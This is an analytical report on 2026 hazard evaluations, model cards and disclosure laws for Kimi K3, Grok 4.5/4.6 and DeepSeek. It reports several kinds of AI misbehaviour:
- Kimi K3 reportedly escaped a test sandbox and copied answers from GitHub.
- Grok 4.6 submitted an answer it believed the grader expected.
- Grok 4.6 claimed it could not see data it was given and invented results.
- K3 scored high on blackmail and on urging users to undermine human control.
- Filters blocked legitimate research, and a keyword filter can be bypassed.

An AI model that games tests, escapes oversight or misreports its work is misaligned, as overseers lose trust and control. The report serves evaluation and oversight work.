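| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
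| Resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honest under pressure to lie (MASK) | 94% | 50.8% |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control of AI | 7% | 95% |

K3 would have seemed honest and extremely cautious to someone who tested only Moonshot's service, while the other copy refused few harmless requests and was honest about half the time. Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the reasoning together, so the audit can't show which of them caused most of these differences. The refusals do point to the filter, because Moonshot's service returned blank replies to 93.1% of the harmless WMDP questions. A tester who marked those blanks as wrong would have given K3 at most about 7% on those questions.

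This problem probably doesn't affect the governments' cyber scores, since K3 went ahead with the attacks the governments asked for. The audit is a stronger reason to doubt any refusal or honesty score for K3 that is reported without the host and settings. The host and settings matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since many companies may run it, each in its own way.

Agarwal carried out the audit alone, with simple one-message tests and no tools. He published most of the logs, but not K3's answers to individual questions on the knowledge tests, so outsiders can't recheck those scores. OpenAI revoked his access key for prohibited biological use after the audit sent biology test questions to OpenAI's models, which it used for comparison and grading.

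### Biology and chemistry

The joint government assessment covered only cyber, and no outside group appears to have published a biological or chemical hazard score for K3 before the weights came out. The clearest biology score came two weeks later, in Agarwal's audit. K3 scored 88.9% on the biology part of WMDP (95% range 87.1% to 90.6%), and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 86.7%.

This adds very little, because WMDP was already saturated in 2025 and a strong new model could hardly have scored much lower.

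LatchBio's benchmarks are a better test of skill, but they cover drug development and the analysis of large biological datasets rather than hazardous work. K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of them. Opus 4.6 did very well on ABC-Bench's DNA-fragment task, so K3 might too, but models with similar scores on one set of biology tests may score differently on another.

K3 did badly on a more demanding kind of task. *ReproBAIT*, published in October 2026, tests whether coding agents can build their own biological AI tools. Designability normally means the share of designs that should fold into the intended shape. K3 scored zero on it in all six of its listed runs on a protein-design tool, which is mildly reassuring about one advanced skill.

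The main outside evidence on K3 in chemistry is indirect. Concordia AI used K3 as a comparison model when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for its November assessment, which came four months after K3 became available for download. It found V4 Pro behind the best open-weight models in both biology and chemistry.

### Moonshot's release and its silence

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised, with a technical report. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news roundup from DeepLearning.AI, called the new licence restrictive, but the restrictions that TechInformed lists are commercial. Some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large products built on K3 must carry its branding. Neither condition is aimed at misuse or applies to someone who runs K3 privately.

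The technical report does not seem to contain risk testing. An outside reader's notes on it, published on Hugging Face as *Kimi K3*, list its contents as architecture, training and infrastructure. Moonshot's launch post includes one warning relevant to safety, which is that K3 may take "unexpected decisions" for the user when instructions are unclear, because its training emphasised long and difficult tasks. Moonshot advises people to set explicit limits.

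Moonshot had a strong commercial reason to keep to its date rather than delay for further testing. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own machines and spread its use, while Moonshot continued to sell access.

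Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly to the joint assessment. In August, the American company Frontier Security reported that K3 had got out of a restricted test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) that K3 had copied the test's answers from GitHub and that UK AISI blamed the test's setup. Moonshot declined to comment on the incident to the newspaper. Agarwal sent Moonshot the audit's findings on 6 August and had received no answer by publication four days later.

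### Justified, or too late to matter

The scores can be used to defend the release. K3 was far behind the best US models, never took full control in a browser task and finished the simulated network only once. The Chinese newspaper's report on the GitHub incident presented the gap as reassuring, under a headline that Chinese models' attack abilities were far below those of American ones. On this reading, the leading labs had already surpassed the model Moonshot released, and defenders could use stronger tools than attackers could download.

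The right comparison is between K3 and GLM-5.2, because someone planning an attack with a downloaded model couldn't use an unprotected copy of the best US model. K3 got six steps further into the network on average, and it finished a long attack in Irregular's tests, where GLM-5.2 had finished none. This was a real advance in what anyone could run without supervision. Cyber scores also can't justify releasing a model whose biological and chemical abilities nobody had properly tested.

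The other reading is that the tests came too late to matter. Moonshot had announced the release date a week before the assessment appeared, and it had not published a capability level at which it would delay. The testers had a few days, ran only a selection of their tests and had no version of K3 fine-tuned for attacks. If they had found something alarming on 23 July, they could have asked Moonshot to delay, but Moonshot had made no public commitment to agree. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes UK AISI's warning that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". UK AISI also estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

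The second reading is the more convincing account of the decision to release K3, since there is no sign that the results affected the date, the weights or the licence. Late results can still help people who defend networks, and may influence the next release.

Moonshot did change its practice three months later. When it launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training so that the open release would not extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It also published scores from its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the comparison with other models:

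| Model | Moonshot's exploit test |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim, but left it more than twice as good as K3 at this test. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, which may be one reason. Leaving hacking material out of the new training would not remove what K3 had already learned, and better general coding skills probably help with exploits too.

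It isn't clear whether the outside tests caused the change. AsiaOne connects it with growing fears about AI-powered hacking, and China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before. Moonshot had measured a dangerous ability and acted on the result before releasing the weights, which it had not publicly done for K3. But Moonshot's limit is relative to other models, so the limit will rise as they improve. OpenAI's researchers had warned about this gradual drift in 2025.

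## July to September 2026: Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and the LatchBio tests

While outside groups were testing Kimi K3, xAI released the closed models Grok 4.5, on 8 July 2026 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Grok 4.6, on 12 August. LatchBio, the company that had noticed K3's preoccupation with its grader, then tested how well Grok 4.6 spots hidden biological hazards. It found that the model, still under the same name, had improved a lot within three weeks of its release, but neither LatchBio nor xAI explained why.

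(xAI became SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), but its model cards use both names.)

xAI dated the Grok 4.5 card 14 July, six days after the launch. This was late, but Grok 4's users had waited six weeks. The Grok 4.6 card has the same date as the model's release, though Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) complained the next day that there was no card.

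### What the cards report

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives scores for both models. xAI switched off its production safeguards for these tests. The last column has the example thresholds from its February 2025 draft framework.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Example threshold, 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 65.5% | 67.4% | 15% |
| WMDP, biology | 90.9% | 90.0% | 65% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 87.3% | 85.3% | None |
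| WMDP, cyber | 83.2% | 90.1% | 50% |
| ProtocolQA, without answer choices | 87.0% | 79.6% | None |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 79.0% | 79.7% | None |
| CVE-Bench | 35.2% | 39.8% | None |

Most of the differences between the two models are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest change is a rise of nearly seven points on the cyber part of WMDP. The CVE-Bench scores look oddly low, since Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% when CAISI ran a test of that name in 2025. Either the two set-ups differ a lot or xAI's testing didn't bring out Grok's full ability.

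xAI wrote that Grok 4.6's cyber gains were mostly in defence, and that outside evaluators who tested an unrestricted version had confirmed its results. As with Grok 4, it did not name them.

The safeguards consist of refusal training, standing instructions and, on some products, filters for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. With these safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests in xAI's own tests, and Grok 4.6 refused all of them. A standard set of jailbreaks worked 0.73% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 0.04% on Grok 4.6, but the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a public test, rose from 1.5% for Grok 4.5 to 3.9% for Grok 4.6. These low averages are consistent with outsiders having cheaply broken Grok 4.5's safeguards, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

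### A threshold without a number

On biology and chemistry, xAI wrote in the Grok 4.5 card that the model had "solid but sub-threshold dual-use knowledge", meaning knowledge useful for both research and weapons. In the Grok 4.6 card, it wrote that the model scored below the safety thresholds in xAI's framework. It concluded that each model offered "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Neither card states whether the model had reached a cyber threshold.

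This looks like a threshold determination, and it is more than xAI published for Grok 4. But the two cards and xAI's frameworks don't give the score at which a model would reach the threshold.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from the end of December, keeps the two numerical conditions of the August 2025 version, on restricted biology and chemistry questions (fewer than 1 in 20 answered) and on dishonesty in MASK (fewer than 1 in 2). Both still measure behaviour, and the framework sets no limit for any test of ability. (Neither Grok card reports BioLP-Bench or Cybench, two of the ability tests that the framework lists.)

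Grok 4.5 and 4.6 probably met both December conditions. Based on the refusal rates above, Grok 4.5 answered about 1 in 48 dangerous biology requests and 1 in 30 dangerous chemistry requests, although the framework may refer to different questions. The dishonesty rate on MASK was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. Grok 4's rate had been 43%, but xAI had since changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying.

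xAI had replaced the December framework before it released either model. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no numbers for them. The Grok 4.6 card cites this version as the document that defines the capability thresholds, so a reader who follows the reference still can't check the claim. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) made a similar complaint about five companies, including xAI, whose updated frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

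The only limits xAI has published for these ability tests are the examples in its 2025 draft, and both models exceed every one that applies. On VCT, the models scored more than four times the example limit and about three times the virologists' average. If xAI used all 322 questions, they also did much better than GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% in SecureBio's test.

xAI could still be right about uplift despite these scores, because models that scored high on VCT gave novices little measurable help in the Boston laboratory trial. But xAI's conclusion is about people who already have training. The trial excluded them, and xAI cited no other evidence about how much Grok would help them.

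### Two versions of the Grok 4.5 card

xAI revised the Grok 4.5 card on 20 July without listing the changes. The most important one concerns CyberGym. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) originally put Grok 4.5 first with 80.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 73.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 0.0%. Opus had scored zero because it refused every task, as xAI acknowledged in a note. A chart meant to compare hacking ability therefore showed one of the strongest models as having none.

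In the revised card, xAI took rivals' scores from their developers' own cards, using results without safeguards where it could. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%. xAI also added Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both beat Grok, so Grok fell from first to third with the same score. (The Grok 4.6 card then gives 79.0% for Grok 4.5, without explaining the difference.)

xAI also changed its account of how it had run WMDP. According to the first version, the safeguards were on, but according to the revision they were off. The scores are identical, so either the first description was wrong or the safeguards had made no difference.

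The revision also seems to have introduced an error. For a web-research test, it gives Grok and Opus the exact scores they got on an unrelated database test. The mistake has nothing to do with hazards, but it suggests that xAI didn't check the revision very carefully. xAI did include a list of changes when it revised the Grok 4.6 card on 17 August.

### Hazards hidden in the data

The refusal tests in xAI's cards mostly use requests whose wording reveals the danger or at least hints at it. LatchBio and its partner American Wetware built a benchmark for agents in which the wording can be misleading. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, describe its two kinds of task:

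- The 61 routine tasks come from published research. Many contain alarming words, such as the name of a toxin, although the work has a legitimate purpose, such as developing an antidote.
- The 46 hidden-hazard tasks look like ordinary laboratory requests. The agent can discover the danger only by examining the attached data.

Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks, and access to the full set is restricted. The routine tasks carry some risk, but Wintermute and colleagues argue that an agent that refuses them is stricter than the journals that published the research.

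They tested 16 configurations, each a model combined with a harness, the software that lets it work as an agent. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for a total of 5,136 runs. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden-hazard tasks. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hidden-hazard ones.

Configurations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other (the correlation was 0.91), which suggests that most refusals were reactions to wording. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model began work. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. A filter like this blocks researchers who write "toxin", and a person can get past it by leaving the word out and attaching a file.

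A failure to refuse can mean that the model detected the hazard and helped anyway, or that it lacked the biological knowledge to detect it. The benchmark therefore measures both the tendency to refuse and the ability to recognize hazards, so a model could score better just by improving at biology. Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. These figures are preliminary because the filters blocked so many runs.

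### Grok's results

The July paper covers Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, so its figure of about 13% is the baseline for Grok. The companies' September reports give no separate figures for Grok 4.5 or for the first version of Grok 4.6.

LatchBio tested Grok 4.6 on ordinary biology tasks the day after its release. Across the 1,716 runs in LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model*, the model performed at about the level of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for much less money. It reasoned five to eight times as much as Grok 4.5. But in over 10% of runs it claimed it couldn't see data it had been given, and it sometimes made up a result. The report contains no refusal scores.

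On 1 September, LatchBio reported that the version of Grok 4.6 then in service was the best model it had tested on BioSecBench-Refusal, and significantly better than the earlier versions it had tested. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published the same day, reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hidden-hazard tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. xAI wrote that no other model had scored above 50% on both.

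xAI also gave an overall score of 62.1%, averaged across harnesses, and called it a "trial-weighted harmonic mean". The ordinary harmonic mean of the two figures is close to that:

2 × 59.2 × 64.8 / (59.2 + 64.8) = 61.9%

Weighting the figures by the number of tasks of each kind gives 62.3%, so weighting and averaging probably account for the small gap. LatchBio called the score a "weighted sum", which is a different calculation from a harmonic mean. The choice hardly matters for Grok 4.6, because its two figures are close, but it could change how strict models rank. A model that refused everything would get 0% by the harmonic mean and 43% by a sum weighted by task numbers.

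xAI claimed that Grok 4.6 detects and refuses dangerous queries more reliably than any other frontier system tested. That is doubtful if it refers to refusals alone, since the strictest configuration in the July paper, an Opus model, refused 62% of the hidden-hazard tasks. Grok's real advantage is that it refused nearly as many while still completing most of the routine work.

Grok 4.6 still failed to refuse about four in ten of the hidden-hazard tasks and failed to complete over a third of the routine ones. Because there were only 46 hidden-hazard tasks, the margin of error on its 59.2% refusal rate could be as large as 14 points either way, so its refusal rate on other tasks of this kind might be below 50%.

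The way Grok refused is more encouraging. LatchBio found that nearly all the refusals came from the model itself, not from filters. In one task, Grok detected that a harmless cover story didn't match the attached file. In others, it identified viral sequences that the testers had split into fragments. An attacker can't get round this kind of check just by choosing different words.

Still, misleading labels and disguised files may also lead a model to treat a task as a test. In LatchBio's August runs, Grok 4.6 once calculated an answer of 800 but submitted 100, on the grounds that "the evaluation setup expects 100". If Grok also treats a disguised file as a sign of a test, it might refuse less often in real use. LatchBio's September report doesn't discuss this possibility.

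### Did outside testing cause the improvement?

The timing suggests that LatchBio's tests might have prompted xAI to improve Grok 4.6. The model improved on LatchBio's benchmark within 20 days of its release, and xAI could have read about the benchmark and Grok's poor results in July. xAI also had less reason to look for the problem on its own, since Grok 4.6 already refused 100% of dangerous requests in its main biology and chemistry refusal tests.

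But neither company wrote that xAI had changed the model because of LatchBio's tests. xAI's post compares Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3 and doesn't mention an earlier version of 4.6. LatchBio did not give the dates of its tests of the earlier versions or say whether it had sent xAI the results.

xAI may have planned the change anyway. Its own tests already showed Grok becoming more cautious. On an internal set of high-risk biology questions, the refusal rate had risen from 83.3% for Grok 4.5 to 90.7% for Grok 4.6. Another internal test, which mixes questions that Grok should answer with ones that it should refuse, gave Grok 4.6 only 47.8%, so xAI did have a reason of its own to keep working on this. Companies also commonly adjust models after launch.

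RefusalBench gives some support to this alternative, because it found that an earlier Grok was already good at telling risk levels apart. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set repeats the same task with three targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. In May 2026, they gave every prompt to each of 19 models five times.

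They measured how well a model distinguishes the risk levels with Youden's *J*, which here is the refusal rate on the highest-risk prompts minus the refusal rate on the harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of the highest-risk prompts and 85% of the harmless ones has a *J* of 0.05, while one that refuses 80% and 5% has a *J* of 0.75.

Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, but was only seventh by overall refusal rate. It also refused all 75 attempts to get an answer to 15 plainly harmful prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the main prompts, including most of the harmless ones, so a ranking by refusal rate would have made it look like the safest model. (It refused under 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER, which shows how much these rates depend on the questions and the set-up.)

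Grok 4.20 did well when the prompt named the target, but the Grok models in LatchBio's July paper missed most hazards they had to find in a file. By September, Grok 4.6 was finding many more of them. xAI was probably already training Grok to refuse more selectively, and LatchBio's benchmark may have shown the company a specific weakness to fix. The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much of the improvement came from each.

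The companies' relationship is also unclear. They evidently coordinated, since they published on the same day and xAI described details from LatchBio's test runs. xAI called the analysis independent. LatchBio sells audits and adversarial testing of AI models, according to its *Latch Biosecurity*, so xAI is at least a potential customer. Neither company said in its post whether xAI paid for the tests. LatchBio isn't among the 14 evaluation partners xAI thanked in the Grok 4.6 card, which suggests it had no formal part in the launch tests.

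LatchBio's August report on Grok 4.6 describes the model's faults at length, while its September report on the same model lists only strengths and leaves out the hazards that Grok missed. This doesn't show that xAI influenced the findings, but they would have been easier to trust if LatchBio had said whether it was paid and who chose the publication date.

### One name, several models

A customer who asked for "Grok 4.6" in mid-August and again in September may have got models with very different refusal behaviour, and the name would not have revealed the change. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* lists a single version, "grok-4.6", with no date in the identifier. Marshall and colleagues had found similar changes when they repeated the BioTIER tests on hosted models.

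xAI's own card has the same problem. Its scores describe what was the final version of Grok 4.6 in August, and the list of changes from 17 August doesn't mention a new version of the model. The card's ability scores and LatchBio's September refusal scores may therefore belong to different models, and combining them could give a misleading picture of the risk.

It helps to date and repeat the tests, but only xAI can say which version answered or keep the old one available for comparison. LatchBio's score was also soon out of date as a guide to xAI's newest model, because Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, according to the jobs site Simplify.

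## Disclosure laws and release practice up to December 2026

xAI's card for Grok 4.6 put the model below a safety threshold without giving the number, and American law may well allow that. California and the European Union now require some developers to publish or file safety information about new models, and New York will do so from January 2027. All three leave developers to choose most of the tests and to decide how much ability counts as dangerous. China does set pass marks, though for a different kind of test.

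### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The act covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

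These large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon counts, as does a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds, safeguards and use of outside evaluations, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

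A developer must also post a report by the time it releases each new frontier model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists risk-assessment results and third-party evaluations among the contents, but only large developers must include them. Smaller developers have much less to disclose. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's basic list, which is essentially the same as California's: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A small company could report all of these without mentioning viruses or hacking.

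New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the releases described so far. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a model card can serve as the report, that developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and that a new state office can write further rules. The Act uses California's computing threshold and applies to developers who make their models available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That should include a Beijing company whose weights New Yorkers can download. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, as in California.

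A benchmark score alone would not satisfy either law, because a large developer must summarise its own assessment of catastrophic risk. But the developer could write a framework in which that assessment consists mostly of benchmark scores. Neither law specifies which tests to run, how hard to try to elicit a model's capabilities, or what result should stop a release. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

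The deadline is more precise, since California law requires the information to be published by launch day. xAI dated the Grok 4.5 card six days after the launch, so the report was late unless xAI had published the required information elsewhere in time. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and he does not appear to have brought one over Grok 4.5.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to be vague. In February 2026, a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had written down what it would do at a given level of danger. A company that never stated a threshold would be much harder to accuse of ignoring it.

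### Why DeepSeek-R1 falls outside these laws

The computing threshold excludes R1 by a wide margin. A common estimate of the computing used to train a model is:

operations ≈ 6 × (parameters used per token) × (training tokens)

DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier model DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

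Training V3 took about a thirtieth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added far too little to close the gap. A successor three times as large, trained on three times as much text, would need nine times the computing, or about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is still less than a third of the threshold.

A finding in *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Ten months after Governor Newsom signed the bill, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models, but it could attack small, weakly defended company networks.

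### The European code

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. By the estimate above, R1 is below this threshold too, but the hypothetical successor would exceed it. The Act covers foreign companies that put models on the EU market, and its exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk.

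These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. These include Grok 4, which xAI had launched three weeks earlier. The Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August 2026.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Its safety chapter lists chemical, biological and cyber misuse among the risks to assess. Signatories define risk tiers in advance, test the model against them and send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report before release. A question set like WMDP could supply some of the evidence, but the code also calls for a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable and, in most cases, independent outside evaluators.

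This comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring a threshold determination, but the full report goes to the regulator. The public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A developer could therefore comply fully without making its reasoning public.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code at all. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on eight companies by a US nonprofit, urged DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba to consider signing. Its reviewers also found that companies across the industry fell short of emerging standards such as the code, especially on independent oversight and measurable thresholds. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance in some other way.

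### Chinese rules and voluntary promises

China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. A company offering one in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. To pass under the accompanying national standard, in force since November 2025, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

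These tests measure whether a model will answer or refuse, and most of the risks they cover concern content such as political speech, discrimination and privacy. A high VCT score would not affect whether a model passes. The results go to regulators. The pass marks apply to a service, so they do little to restrain someone running a downloaded copy.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that China's binding rules on content labels and incident reporting, along with its voluntary risk management standards, gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones in some areas.

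Voluntary commitments come closer to requiring a threshold determination. Z.ai signed the same Seoul commitments as xAI in May 2024, agreeing to set thresholds for severe risks and explain publicly how it applies them. At the end of 2025, the institute was still asking Z.ai to publish its full safety framework. DeepSeek was among the Chinese companies that promised safety testing in December 2024, a month before it released R1.

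| Rule | Open-weight and foreign developers | Would a benchmark score satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered above 10^26 operations, but only large companies must report on hazards | No, though it could form part of a large developer's summary |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same, if the model is available in New York | No, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act and code | Covered if the model poses systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | No, it is one piece of evidence among several |
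| Chinese service rules | Covered when they offer a public service in mainland China | No, the required tests concern content and refusals |
| Seoul commitments | Signatories only | No, they also call for thresholds |

### What eight companies had disclosed by late 2025

The institute also compared what each company had published about dangerous-capability tests on a leading model, using evidence up to 8 November 2025. The last column gives each company's grade for risk assessment as a whole.

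| Company and model | Biology and chemistry tests | Cyber tests | Result against the company's own thresholds | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, mainly biology | Yes | Tested against two levels for weapons; no formal cyber threshold | B |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes, mainly biology | Yes | Treated as "High" in biology and chemistry | B |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Below its thresholds, but past an early-warning level in cyber | C+ |
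| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes, without details | Yes, with few details | None given | D |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | None given | D |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None given | D+ |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None given | D |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned | None given | D |

xAI had published scores on six hazard tests and got the same grade as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had published none. Z.ai had published none either and did slightly better. The grade also covers outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws, and Z.ai had let outside evaluators publish safety results without censorship. I think the grade undervalues xAI's disclosures, since Grok 4's VCT score told the public more about biological capability than anything Z.ai had released. But the Future of Life Institute's comparison is right that xAI did not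 classify the model against a safety framework.

The panel also criticized the leading companies. It noted that Anthropic had left human uplift trials out of its latest round of risk assessment, and that outside reviewers across the industry were not truly independent.

### What changed in 2026

Three of the five companies that the panel might have called laggards in hazard reporting published more in 2026, or at least kept publishing. The table lists each company's most recent documented release.

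| Developer and model | Safety document | Hazard results it released or commissioned | Threshold determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia AI's assessment, November 2026 | Biology, chemistry and cyber | None |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Technical blog post, October 2026 | Its own test of exploiting software flaws | None, only an aim not to advance the open-weight frontier in cyber |
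| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | None known | None in cyber | None known |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned by the institute in 2025 | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | Model card, August 2026 | Biology, chemistry and cyber | "Below" an unstated threshold in biology and chemistry; none in cyber |

The Z.ai and Alibaba rows are the least reliable guide to current practice because both companies have released newer models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.5. xAI also released Grok 4.7 in September.

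DeepSeek and Moonshot changed their practices the most. In 2025 neither published a dangerous-capability result with its main release, but by the end of 2026 DeepSeek had paid for an outside assessment and Moonshot had trained a model to be worse at hacking. Both steps were voluntary under American law unless the models' training passed the computing threshold. DeepSeek's assessment came three months after the date in the model's name, so a developer covered by SB 53 couldn't have relied on it at release.

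DeepSeek had good reason to test V4 thoroughly for biological risks before releasing it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek put the model three to six months behind the leading models. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as "High" in biology and chemistry. These comparisons concern general ability, and OpenAI's classification was precautionary, so they don't show that V4 would reach "High". But they suggest that it was close enough that a developer should tell the public whether it does.

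OpenAI published a risk determination for Astra, with reasons that critics could dispute. Critics of GLM-5.2 first have to choose a risk threshold themselves, because Z.ai has not stated one.

### Government decisions about DeepSeek

Governments have restricted DeepSeek many times, but the best-known restrictions concern user data and Chinese state influence. Most came within weeks of R1's release, before anyone had published a hazard score for it.

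| Decision or proposal | Main stated concern |
|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority blocks DeepSeek's processing of Italians' data, January 2025 | Privacy |
| Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices, February 2025 | Security of government data and foreign influence |
| South Korea suspends new downloads of the app for about two months, February 2025 | Privacy |
| New York State bans DeepSeek from government devices, February 2025 | Surveillance and censorship |
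| US lawmakers propose the No Adversarial AI Act, June 2025 | Federal agencies' use of AI from rival countries |

Such bans make sense as a way to protect data, because a civil servant who pastes a confidential document into DeepSeek's app sends it to servers in China, regardless of how the model does on a virology test. CAISI's later hijacking results support the same sort of restriction because they concern the safety of the model's users. But hazard tests are about people who run the weights on private machines, and a ban on the app doesn't affect them.

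Jack Clark reported outside hazard results to the US Congress in his written answers about R1-0528, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek when he warned against relying on foreign AI. Neither the answers nor the warning was a decision to restrict a model because of its score.

In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. Outside hazard tests of these models now exist, but the government has not publicly said what score would lead it to change its advice.

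### Assessors inside the companies

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026) observes that outside testers have mostly worked through external interfaces. It proposes placing independent assessors inside the developers, with access to staff, documents and internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the summer 2026 attack in which OpenAI's autonomous systems targeted the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

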